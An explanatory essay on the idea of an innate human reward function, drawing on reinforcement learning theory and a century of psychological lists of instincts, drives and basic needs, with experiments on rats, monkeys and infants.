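# The innate human reward function: why no list of basic rewards has been agreed

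## What an innate human reward function would be

An innate human reward function is a hypothetical rule that people would have before they learn anything. It would assign each situation or event a positive or negative number, and people would learn what to value from these numbers. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, and psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have borrowed it to think about human motivation. For example, people plausibly learn to want banknotes because banknotes led to things they already found rewarding. Any such explanation, traced back far enough, has to end in something that was rewarding without any learning. Psychologists call these starting points primary reinforcers. The usual examples are food, which is positive, and bodily injury, which is negative. Researchers disagree about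 what else belongs on the list and how much each item counts.

### States, actions, reward and value

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their influential textbook, describe reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximize a numerical reward signal. The learner, or agent, isn't told which actions to take and has to find out by trying them. At each step it observes its state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. A later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot distinguishes only two states, high and low battery charge. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 for recharging.

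The agent tries to maximize the sum of rewards over the long run, with later rewards usually counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. With γ at 0, the agent acts only for the next reward, so a robot with this setting would never recharge.

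A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there onwards. Recharging brings the robot no reward, but it can still be the best action because it leads to a state from which many cans are within reach. Sutton and Barto also give an example in which value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward. An agent wanders at random over a grid of 25 squares and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square earns a reward of 10, but the value of being there is only 8.8, because the agent then lands in a spot where it will probably hit the edge. Leaving another special square earns a reward of 5, and its value is 5.3, because the agent lands somewhere better. An agent that chooses well picks its actions by value, but it has to estimate values from the rewards it experiences, and Sutton and Barto point out that without rewards there could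 be no values.

### How a sound acquires value

The most common way to estimate values is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction toward the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. Julia Haas explains it with a weather forecast in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday only 60%. The forecaster can use Tuesday's estimate to lower Monday's right away.

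Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a simple case with reward in it. A mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese. The rule for revising the value of the sound, V(sound), is:

new V(sound) = old V(sound) + α × [r + γV(next) − old V(sound)]

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the mouse expected and what it found. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the mouse corrects at once. Suppose the cheese gives a reward r of 1 and α is 0.1. The sound means nothing to the mouse at first, so its old value is 0, and nothing of interest follows the cheese, so V(next) is also 0. The error is then 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the new value of the sound is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. On the next pairing the mouse already expects some reward, so the error shrinks to 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. After twenty pairings the value is about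 0.88, and it keeps rising towards 1. If the cheese then stops coming, the errors turn negative and the value falls back towards 0.

Once the sound has a value, a cue that comes before it can gain value too. Suppose the sound's value is 1, γ is 0.9, and a light now comes on before the sound. No reward arrives between the light and the sound, but the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the light's value rises from 0 to 0.09. In this way a learner can come to value things that are several steps removed from anything originally rewarding. Banknotes are the standard human example. Neuroscientists take the rule seriously as a description of animals because the firing of dopamine neurons closely resembles the error term.

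The calculation takes the reward of 1 for the cheese as given. Temporal-difference learning explains how values change once there is a reward, and it would work the same way if sawdust had the 1 instead. The reward function determines that cheese gets a 1 and sawdust does not.

### The two jobs of reward

In the standard theory, the reward is a single number that defines the best behaviour, which is whatever maximizes the return. The agent also learns from the reward, using it to revise its estimates and behaviour. Sutton and Barto go further with their reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of such a number. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

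The two jobs coincide for an engineer, who chooses the reward function to teach the behaviour they want. A chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Sutton and Barto warn against adding rewards for capturing pieces, because the program might then learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

Nobody wrote a reward function for people, and nothing outside them assigns their rewards. Haas quotes the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward. A video game awards points for finishing a level, but the world awards none for eating an apple. The apple supplies a taste, and something in the person has to turn that taste into a reward. To account for this, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, divide the theory's environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, which is inside the animal's body but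 outside the part that learns and decides. All of an animal's reward signals come from the internal part. They also point out that psychologists use "reward" for the object or event, such as the apple, whereas the theory's reward is a number that corresponds to a signal in the brain.

No engineer has ensured that what teaches people also defines their best behaviour, so the two can differ. De Font-Reaulx argues that whatever teaches people must be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, and signals triggered by calories, sex and bodily harm fit that description well. Whatever defines their best behaviour ought to be something they are trying to achieve. If the innate signals did this too, science and love would only be means to getting more of them, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced the signals directly (wireheading). People regard this as a disorder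 and can resist it on reflection.

Some theorists, including Juechems and Summerfield, therefore propose that reward comes from people's acquired goals. A person who wants to get married or finish a degree is rewarded by getting closer to it. De Font-Reaulx replies that people acquire such goals by learning, and that this learning needs a target of its own, which the goals were supposed to provide. This is a good objection, at least to accounts in which all reward comes from acquired goals, but it leaves room for a mixed account in which goals build on a few innate rewards. De Font-Reaulx prefers a third position, in which the target of learning is what is worth having, and innate signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance.

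The objections about love and wireheading apply only to the claim that innate reward is what people ultimately aim at. De Font-Reaulx's own account relies on the separate claim that people learn from innate signals. One can therefore ask what the innate rewards are without first settling what people ultimately aim at.

### Butlin's definition

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers whether AI systems should take human reward as their guide to what people value. He defines a person's reward function only by its role in learning, as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of value learning. The word "innate" is needed because learned values also affect later learning, as the value of the sound affected the value of the light. Without it, the reward function would include everything a person had ever come to care about.

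Butlin gives food, sex and some social interactions as examples of innate positive rewards, and injury and illness as negative ones. He excludes ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships because people have to learn to value them. The distinction is between what a person values innately and what they come to value through experience, so it does not separate bodily pleasures from higher ones. People learn to value ice cream, for example, but value some kinds of company innately. Butlin calls the innate values a person's most fundamental ones in the sense that the others derive from them and would have been different in different circumstances. He offers these items as illustrations rather than a complete list, and "some social interactions" could cover anything from a mother's touch to the approval of strangers.

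Other quantities lie close to reward, and people easily mistake them for it.

- Fitness is success in leaving descendants, which no organism observes directly, and Singh and colleagues accordingly treat it as a separate function, by which evolution would judge how good a reward function is.
- Learned value is the expectation of reward, so that in Haas's example grinding the beans has value for someone who wants coffee, although only drinking the coffee is rewarding.
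- A preference is a ranking of options that shows in choice or judgement, and although much AI research, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it, writes preferences down as a reward function, *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cautions that a function inferred from what people do may not represent reward in the ordinary sense.
- Pleasure is an experience that feels good, one of the states that Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, calls valenced, whereas nothing in the definition of a reward signal requires that anyone feel it.
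- Welfare is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, and whether a life full of reward would be such a life is a question that Butlin has to argue about, which he could not do if the two were the same by definition.

### What a finished specification must supply

"Food, sex, company, no injuries" is a start on a list, but nobody could compute anything from it. A finished specification of the innate human reward function would have to supply six things:

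1. the triggers, that is, the events or conditions that produce reward;
2. the magnitude of the reward from each trigger;
3. the way in which these magnitudes depend on the state of the body;
4. the rule for combining rewards that arrive together;
5. evidence that the items are innate;
6. a demonstration that the items and a learning rule together yield the values that human adults have.

The triggers are hard to name. The body detects sweetness, texture, warmth or a full stomach rather than food as such, so a specification has to identify which of these produces the reward. Social triggers are harder still. The essay *Reward Function Design* hypothesises that the innate drives behind sociality, morality and self-image do not respond to outward behaviour alone, and that reward also depends on some crude reading of what is going on in the person's own brain. If this is right, no list of outward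 stimuli can be complete.

Magnitudes matter because a learner constantly has to weigh one reward against another. In a task that never ends, only the differences between rewards matter. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, where γ is the discount factor, so the order of the states doesn't change. In a task that can end, the zero point matters too. A robot in a maze that receives −1 for each step learns to get out quickly. If each of those rewards is raised by 2, the robot receives 1 for every step it stays inside, and the best policy is never to leave. Human lives end, and people have some control over when, so a specification that got all the differences right and the zero point wrong could still predict the wrong behaviour.

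The magnitude of the reward for a given trigger also varies. Singh and colleagues note that the reward from food depends on how hungry the animal is. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a one-line sketch of the human reward function that lists "eating-when-hungry" where others list food. A specification would have to give the reward from food at every level of hunger, from starving to overfull, and do the same for warmth, rest and any other reward that varies with the body's condition.

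In the standard theory, the reward at any moment is a single number, however many things contribute to it. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, and so decides how much speed is worth giving up for smoothness. For humans, researchers would have to discover the corresponding trade-offs, such as how an hour of hunger weighs against an hour of loneliness, and these may not exist. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes the claim that maximizing a single number can account for all intelligence, natural and artificial. Butlin adds that people seem to learn values through several systems at once, and that if these systems use different reward functions, a person has no unique reward function.

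Evidence that a reward is innate has to show that it wasn't learned from another reward. A learned reward, like the mouse's sound, fades when the thing it predicts stops coming, which suggests one test. Singh and colleagues apply this test to exploration, which stays motivating even when no other reward follows. They add that children explore too soon after birth to have learned it from food or comfort. Few other candidates have both kinds of evidence.

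Showing that the list suffices is the most demanding of the six demonstrations. *Perils* gives the general idea that pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, there are various social drives, and a learning algorithm shapes a creature's motivations out of these. To demonstrate this, someone would have to take a definite list and a definite learning rule, add something like a human upbringing, and derive an adult who is fond of ice cream, loyal to particular friends and perhaps absorbed in mathematics. Putting friendship and mathematics on the list at the start would make this adult easier to derive, but someone would then have to prove that each added item is innate.

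## The lists that psychologists have proposed

Early twentieth-century psychologists proposed instincts freely, and by the 1920s a sociologist could collect thousands of them from books by psychologists and others. Later psychologists proposed shorter lists, based on bodily needs, questionnaires, evolutionary theory or animal brains. Each of these shorter lists has some supporting evidence, but none includes all six parts of a finished specification.

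### Instincts and the revolt against them

The British psychologist William McDougall proposed the most influential early list in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908). He defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice certain objects, feel a particular emotion about them and act on them in a particular way. He listed seven human instincts, each with its own emotion: flight (fear), repulsion (disgust), curiosity (wonder), pugnacity (anger), self-abasement, self-assertion and parental care. He added reproduction, herding together, acquisition and construction. He thought hunger was also based on an instinct, but one that experience soon reshapes.

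An instinct in this sense differs from an innate reward, which is something a person learns from. A frightened child hides without having learned that hiding would keep it safe. But many of McDougall's instincts imply rewards. If people are uneasy alone and content in a crowd, for example, they have a reason to learn how to find one.

McDougall had two tests for a basic instinct. The higher animals should show something similar, and the impulse should sometimes become abnormally strong in a person whose other impulses stay normal. Herding passes the first test because an ox that strays from its herd is distressed until it gets back. He thought it passed the second because some patients with agoraphobia cannot bear to be alone. The second test is weak because learned tastes can also become abnormally strong, as a compulsive gambler's taste for card games does. Still, the tests let McDougall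 exclude some candidates. He rejected a religious instinct, doubted that there was one of rivalry, and complained that inventing instincts was an easy way to solve psychological problems. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, his list had grown from 11 instincts to 16 by 1936, and the additions included rivalry and religion.

In *Are There Any Instincts?*, a paper he read in December 1919, the American psychologist Knight Dunlap objected to the way such lists group behaviour. He accepted that people do many things without learning them, such as sucking in infancy. But McDougall grouped activities by their results, so that the instinct of flight covered everything that gets an animal away from danger. Dunlap compared this to a filing system, which can have two headings or a thousand, depending on its purpose. A man chasing a deer and a man chasing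 a woman make many of the same movements, and they are assigned different instincts only because the observer is interested in the outcome. Such a grouping does harm when people mistake it for a discovery, as when a writer assumed a pugnacious instinct and then deduced that there would always be war.

The sociologist Luther Lee Bernard, in *Instinct* (1924), counted the instincts in 495 books by 412 authors. He found 14,046 mentions of 5,759 types, including an instinct to avoid eating the apples from one's own orchard. *A Re-examination of the Concept of Instinct* (Allee, Nissen and Nimkoff, 1953) still cited the figure, as about six thousand. The figure exaggerates the disagreement among psychologists, because Bernard's sources included novels and travel books, and 2,474 of the types came from phrases containing "instinctive" or "instinctively". Only 1,594 were specific instincts, and some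 of these were mentioned far more often than others. Sex and reproduction came first with 853 mentions, and curiosity alone had 138, from 38 authors. Bernard's better complaint, which Dunlap also made, was that authors usually named an instinct by the purpose it served and did not say which stimulus set off which response.

McDougall called the reaction obscurantist in *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* But according to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, the concept of instinct rapidly fell into disrepute and disuse in American psychology.

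### Drive reduction

Clark Hull, the leading American theorist of learning in the 1940s, replaced the list with a principle. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he proposed that an event is rewarding when it reduces a biological need, such as hunger, thirst or the need to escape injury. Anything else that people want has become attractive by association. An infant, for instance, loves its mother because she brings milk. Hull also had a formula for the strength of the tendency to act:

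E = H × D

In Hull's theory, H is the strength of the habit and D is the drive, which pools all active needs. A rat that knows the way to the food but has just eaten has a high H and a D near 0, so it stays where it is. No other list in this section comes as close to a finished specification. The theory specifies a trigger, a magnitude (the size of the reduction), a dependence on the state of the body and a way of pooling needs. It was also precise enough for experiments to refute it.

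Sheffield and Roby (1950), in *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste*, gave hungry rats a solution of saccharin, which tastes sweet but passes through the body chemically unchanged and so did nothing for their hunger. The rats preferred it to water, learned to run to where they could get it, and went on working for it. This counts against an explanation that Hull's supporters could offer, that sweetness was only an acquired reward because it had come with nourishment earlier in the rats' lives. An acquired reward should fade once nourishment stops following it. Because the rats might have been working for the water in the solution, experimenters later used dry pellets of saccharin and kaolin, a clay. After 250 trials the rats showed no sign of tiring of running for the pellets or eating them.

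*Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2012) gives Hull's side some support. Animals still liked a sweet taste without nutrition, but it was a much weaker reward than sugar, and only for sugar did they work harder over time. Nutrients can also act as a reward without being tasted. In a 1988 experiment that Anthony Sclafani recalls in SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, rats drank a flavoured solution while a tube delivered carbohydrate straight to their stomachs. They came to choose that flavour 96% of the time, although they had unlimited food and no shortage to make up. "Food" therefore covers at least two rewards, one from taste and one from nutrients after they reach the stomach, and neither requires a hungry animal. Some current homeostatic models keep part of Hull's idea by defining reward by the body's distance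 from an ideal state.

Robert Butler (1953) showed that monkeys will work for a view. He shut rhesus monkeys in an opaque box with two small doors, each marked with a card of a different colour. If a monkey pushed the door with the right colour, it could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned to choose the right colour with the view as their only reward. In a later experiment Butler varied the view, and the monkeys opened the door most often to see another monkey, less often for a toy train, and least for things like an empty chamber. Some theorists defended Hull by adding an exploratory drive, but giving every unexplained activity its own drive would turn the drives back into a list of instincts.

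The best-known experiment concerned love. Harlow, Butler's colleague at the University of Wisconsin, noticed that infant monkeys in his laboratory clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and were upset when staff took the pads away for washing. In *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), he reported giving eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers each, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four of the infants got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother. According to Simply Psychology's *Harlow Monkey Experiment*, both groups gained weight at the same rate, and both often spent 17 or 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and little more than an hour on the wire one.

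Hull's theory implies that the infants fed by a wire mother should have grown fonder of her as they learned that she gave milk. Harlow and Zimmerman (1959), in *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, followed the infants for 165 days and found no such change. Harlow (1959), in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, also frightened them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. The infants ran to the cloth mother whichever mother had fed them, and did so more as they got older.

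The experiment refutes the claim that affection is just a by-product of feeding, at least in rhesus monkeys. It also shows how crude an innate trigger can be, since a cloth-covered dummy that never responded was enough. But it doesn't measure the size of the reward, because an infant can only be in one place at a time, and a small preference for cloth could produce the same 17 hours as an overwhelming one.

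### Needs, desires and emotional systems

After drive reduction failed, psychologists could list affection, exploration and much else as basic rewards in their own right. Abraham Maslow had already done so in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) gives the order of his hierarchy of needs as follows: bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, self-esteem, knowledge, beauty and order, and finally self-actualization, which means developing one's talents. Maslow held that a person attends to a higher need only once the lower ones are met, though he allowed for exceptions, such as artists who put their work before food. He relied largely on clinical experience and on the lives of people he admired.

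In *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), Douglas Kenrick and colleagues rebuilt Maslow's hierarchy on evolutionary theory. Their seven motives are immediate bodily needs, self-protection, affiliation, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They removed self-actualization because they thought that developing one's talents mostly serves status and mating. The motives are listed roughly in the order they appear as people grow up, and an earlier motive can take over again at any time. For example, a parent who hears footsteps in the dark stops thinking about status. The evidence is that each motive solves a recurrent problem of survival or reproduction and responds to its own kind of cue.

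Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have the shortest list: competence, relatedness (close ties with other people) and autonomy (acting by one's own choice). Part of the evidence comes from experiments on payment. In 1971 Deci paid students a dollar for each puzzle they solved, and when the pay stopped they spent less of their free time on the puzzles than students he had never paid. This suggests that the students had found the puzzles attractive in themselves and that payment made them less so. Surveys supply more evidence. Grouzet et al. (2005), in *Structure of Goal Contents*, report that people who care most about money, image and popularity have more trouble meeting the three needs, and that questionnaires separate these goals from more personal ones in the United States, Germany, Russia and South Korea. But Deci and Ryan define a need as something people must have to flourish, which is a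 claim about welfare. A person could need something without finding it rewarding, as people need vitamin D without enjoying it.

Steven Reiss, an American psychologist, and Susan Havercamp, a graduate student, wrote more than 300 statements, such as "I love learning new skills" and "I must avoid pain", and asked people to rate how much they agreed with them. Ohio State News' *fundamental goals and values identified*, a university press release, says that they had tested more than 2,500 people by 1998. They arrived at 15 desires using factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together from one person to the next. Reiss later settled on 16: power, independence, curiosity, acceptance, order, saving, honour, idealism, social contact, family, status, vengeance, romance, eating, physical activity and tranquillity.

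The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied animals instead. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) he described seven emotional systems, which he wrote in capitals: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (the distress of separation, which he later also called GRIEF) and PLAY. Electrically stimulating particular regions deep in an animal's brain produces behaviour that fits one of these emotions, and animals will work to switch some of the stimulation on and some of it off. This is more direct evidence of reward and punishment than any questionnaire can give. However, most of these systems produce whole patterns of behaviour, and stimulating the brain does not show what normally triggers them.

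The table compares the lists with the six requirements from the previous section.

| List | Triggers | Magnitudes | State of the body | Combining rewards | Evidence that items are innate | Derivation of adult values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instincts | Some, such as loud noise for fear | None | Hunger only | None | Similar behaviour in animals; abnormal excess | A sketch in words |
| Drive reduction | Reduction of a bodily need | Size of the reduction | Yes | Needs pool into one drive | Biological necessity | By association, which fails for affection |
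| Hierarchy of needs | None beyond the body | None | Partly | Lower needs come first | Clinical experience and biographies | None |
| Three needs | None | None | None | None | Links with well-being in several countries | None |
| Sixteen desires | None | Strength on a questionnaire | None | None | Similar motives in animals | None |
| Renovated pyramid | Broad kinds of cue | None | Partly | The most urgent motive takes over | Evolutionary function; order of development | None |
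| Seven emotional systems | Electrodes; some natural triggers | None on a common scale | Partly | None | Similar systems across mammals | None |

Hull's row is the fullest, and his theory is the one the experiments overturned. The later lists are harder to refute partly because they specify less.

### Why the lists multiply

Psychologists have not agreed how finely to divide human motives. Bernard quotes the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who found four methods of classifying instincts in use: by function, by response, by the situation that triggers them and by origin. Different methods can produce different lists from the same facts. McDougall noticed that infants fear loud noises, being held loosely on the stairs and, in some cases, the first dog they meet. Classified by function, these fears share one heading, avoiding danger, but classified by situation they need three. Reiss counts romance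 as a single desire, whereas Kenrick and colleagues separate finding a mate from keeping one.

The number of headings used to group rewards would not matter if the reward function were complete. If the function gave −5 to a sudden loud noise and −3 to a sudden drop, an infant would learn the same things whether psychologists called these one fear or two. Psychologists argue about the headings because most of their lists contain little else.

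Questionnaires add a further problem, because they measure what adults want after decades of learning. One of Reiss and Havercamp's statements was "I would rather lose my life than lose my honor", and whether someone agrees surely depends in part on where they grew up. Reiss thought that at least 12 of the original 15 desires seemed to have a genetic basis, partly because animals show similar motives. He may be right, but the questionnaire can't show it. His sample eventually passed ten thousand people, including soldiers, cooks, seminary students and people with learning disabilities. He described it as diverse rather than random, which is reasonable for finding out what motives exist but not for showing that they are universal.

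Another problem is that factor analysis works only on differences between people. Everyone finds suffocation terrible, so answers to "I must have air" would hardly vary and would not produce a factor. A reward that all humans share in equal strength would be an ideal candidate for the innate list, but this method would miss it. The factors also depend on which statements the researchers wrote. These problems remain even if people answer honestly, which they mostly seem to do. Scores on Reiss's questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.16 with a standard measure of the wish to make a good impression.

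Like "food", labels such as "belonging" don't name what an infant's senses detect. What a child learns would also depend on which signal is rewarding. A heated blanket can provide warmth, but a voice that answers requires another person. A signal for "autonomy" is even harder to identify, though an infant might conceivably detect that its own kicks make a mobile move.

Programmers who try to use these lists have to supply numbers that the lists leave out. In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, Yang (2024) built game-playing agents whose reward is a weighted sum of how well the last action served each of several needs. The categories of need come from models like Maslow's hierarchy. The hierarchy doesn't specify how much picking up a weapon in a video game serves the need for safety, so the programmer has to choose a number. The weights aren't fixed from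 the start either. In one version, the agent chooses them along with its actions to maximize its total reward, so it can score well by giving more weight to whichever needs are already being met.

### Curiosity as a test case

Curiosity is a good test case because it appears on most of the lists, under one name or another, and its trigger looks easy to define. McDougall thought people are curious about anything that resembles a familiar object but noticeably differs from it, and that a larger difference produces fear. He didn't say how to measure the difference.

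Computer scientists who build curious machines have had to choose a measure. One option is novelty, which pays for things the learner has rarely met. A common version gives a reward of 1/√N for the Nth encounter, so the first is worth 1 and the fourth 0.5. Another is surprise, where the reward is simply the size of the learner's error in predicting what it will observe. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of the subject, proposed a third in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), where the learner gets its reward for improving its predictions. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed this idea in experiments with robots and called it learning progress:

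LP(t) = E(t − τ) − E(t)

E(t) is the learner's average prediction error over its recent observations at time t, and E(t − τ) is the same average a little earlier. If the error has fallen from 40 to 32, the reward is 8. Even a large error gives no reward if it hasn't changed.

Suppose an infant can look at a screen or a toy. The screen has 100 squares, and each turns black or white at random every second. No learner can predict them better than by guessing, so the infant will always get 50 wrong on average. The toy shows a pattern of 100 squares that can be learned. The infant starts with 50 errors on the toy as well, but makes a fifth fewer with each look, so the errors fall from 50 to 40, then to 32.

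If surprise is the reward, the infant ends up staring at noise, because the screen gives a reward of 50 every time while the toy gives less and less. If novelty is the reward, the infant does the same, because there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures and the screen will practically never repeat one. If learning progress is the reward, the screen gives nothing on average, since 50 − 50 = 0, while the toy gives 10 on the second look and 8 on the third. By the twentieth look the toy gives less than 0.2, and the infant should move on to something else it can learn.

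This case seems to favor learning progress, but the other proposals can be adjusted to fit it. If the infant counts "flickering screen" as one thing instead of counting each picture separately, the novelty wears off as it should. The theorist must then decide again how finely to divide things, this time when defining the trigger. Learning progress also requires a choice, which is how many pictures to average over. The number of wrongly predicted squares varies by chance from one second to the next, so a learner that compares single pictures will often see progress where there is none.

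Experiments on infants narrow the choice a little. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed sequences of events to infants of seven and eight months. The infants were most likely to look away when the next event was either very predictable or very unpredictable. A simple reward for surprise would have kept them looking at the unpredictable ones. The result fits a reward for learning progress, but it also fits McDougall's moderate difference from the familiar and a simple preference for medium complexity that doesn't depend on measuring progress. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall. The infants then preferred that ball to a new toy and tended to bang it on the table, as if to check that it was solid. This counts against a reward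 for novelty alone, but a reward for either surprise or learning progress might produce the same behavior.

### What the lists have in common

The disagreement is arguably smaller than it seems, because most of the lists, though they differ in length, include bodily needs, social contact and some form of curiosity. Some exceptions reflect differences in scope. Deci and Ryan set out to list only psychological needs, and Panksepp treated hunger and thirst separately from his emotional systems. Kenrick and colleagues, however, do not list curiosity as a separate motive. Still, the lists could easily have differed more, given that the researchers started from introspection, questionnaires, evolutionary theory and electrode experiments. Rigoli proposes much the same core, and bases its social and cognitive parts on studies of young children.

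Experiments on animals support this objection. Harlow's infant monkeys wanted contact and Butler's monkeys wanted to look out, and feeding explains neither. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had an adult drop things or struggle with a cupboard door in front of 24 infants aged 18 months. Nearly all of them helped at least once, without praise or payment. Rigoli adds that very young children seek bonds, shared attention and cooperation in every culture researchers have studied. But by 18 months, a child in any culture has had plenty of time to learn that pleasing adults brings rewards, so evidence from newborns is stronger.

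DeCasper and Fifer (1980), in *Of Human Bonding*, tested ten infants less than three days old. Each sucked on a dummy wired to a tape recorder, and the length of the pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the infant heard its own mother or another woman. Eight of the ten changed their rhythm in the direction that produced their mother's voice. The voice was a reward in the strict sense, because the infants learned to do something to hear it. But the result is not evidence that the preference is innate, because the infants had been hearing that voice for months in the womb.

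Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech*, played nonsense speech, rhesus monkey calls and synthetic sounds to 30 newborns, using voices the infants could not have known. The newborns preferred both speech and monkey calls to the synthetic sounds, but showed no preference between the two. Three-month-olds preferred speech to monkey calls. Social contact therefore belongs on the list, but the part of it that concerns voices seems broad enough at birth to include monkey calls.

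## Which rewards are innate and which are learned

An innate reward is one that acts as a reward without the person having learned it, either from another reward or from other people. Newborns could have learned to like their mother's voice in the womb, but they could not have learned to like the calls of rhesus monkeys there.

An innate reward can vary from person to person and change with experience. Rigoli gives the example of addictive drugs, which produce euphoria in practically everyone, although repeated use changes how much a person wants them. Learning plays a part even in hunger. Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when the lever delivered nothing, but soon stopped pressing when it delivered food. They had eaten that food only while hungry, and apparently had to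 taste it while full to learn that it was now worth less to them.

### Three tests for innateness

Researchers look for three signs that a reward is innate: infants show it at birth, people show it in every culture, and it persists when it no longer brings its usual benefit. Each sign can appear in a learned reward or be missing from an innate one.

Some innate rewards are missing at birth. According to one reply to *The heritability of human values*, an essay on genes and values, the innate reward function changes as people grow up, and the sex drive rises at puberty through development rather than learning. Experience also starts before birth. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) recalls a dispute about why newly hatched chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, attributed the pecking to innate forces.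 His critic Daniel Lehrman cited research tracing it to the chick's movements inside the egg, and complained that calling a behaviour innate does nothing to explain how it develops.

A reward found in every culture may be one that every child learns. Affection would be such a reward if Hull had been right that children learn to value it through being fed. Culture can also hide an innate reward or punishment. Chilli burns the mouth, but in some places people find food without spice tasteless (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024, *Value Internalization*). Someone who surveyed only adults there might conclude that people innately enjoy the burn.

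Samples from a single culture are even worse. A study from the 1960s tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion. If even visual perception varies this much between cultures, a motive that psychologists find in American children may not be universal.

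The persistence test relies on learned rewards fading, as the sound did for the mouse. But an animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one cage often starts again in a different cage or after some time has passed, so the cue's value may only have been dormant. Rigoli adds that people largely keep the ethical values they acquired when young. And innate rewards can fade quickly. Food becomes less rewarding over a single meal, and a reward for novelty has to fade as the novelty wears off.

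### Rewards that outlive their source

A learned reward can also keep its value after the thing that made it valuable no longer has any, which is a further difficulty for the persistence test. Rigoli uses experiments showing this effect to argue that the reward function itself is partly learned. His argument depends on whether learning can turn a means into an end. When someone opens a fridge to get chocolate, for example, the chocolate might have a reward value of 10 and the fridge a value of 0, because the fridge is only a means.

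Psychologists have long known that a rat will press a lever just to see a light that used to come before food. They call this conditioned reinforcement. It doesn't show that the light has become an end, because the rat may still expect food to follow. Parkinson and colleagues (2005) ruled this out with a procedure in three steps:

1. They showed rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar dissolved in water, so that the cue came to predict the sugar.
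2. They gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which made them ill and so made the sugar unattractive.
3. They gave the rats a lever that turned on the cue but delivered no sugar.

The rats pressed the lever even though they no longer wanted the sugar. If they had valued the cue only as a means to the sugar, they would have had no reason to press.

In an experiment by Rescorla (1980), animals learned that a light came before food and then, in sessions without food, that a tone came before the light. Rescorla then reduced the value of the food. The animals stopped reacting to the light but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the light was still partly a means to food, whereas the tone had become independent of it. However, nobody has checked whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

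Punishments can be learned in much the same way. Rats avoid a lever that turns on a cue for electric shock, and they prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. So a learner can, in principle, come to like something only because it signals the absence of something bad.

Temporal-difference learning predicts what the rats in Parkinson's study did. The sound's value to the mouse is a stored number that contains no record of the cheese it came from. If the cheese became repulsive, the sound's value would not change until the mouse heard the sound again and something disappointing followed.

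One could therefore object that Parkinson and colleagues found a change in the value function, not the reward function. Rigoli considers this too strict, because the animal treats the stored value as an end when it decides what to do. The disagreement is partly about the word "reward". The rats learned to press a lever for the cue, so it is fair to call the cue a reward. But they would never have cared about it without the sugar, so it is an acquired reward and does not belong on the innate list.

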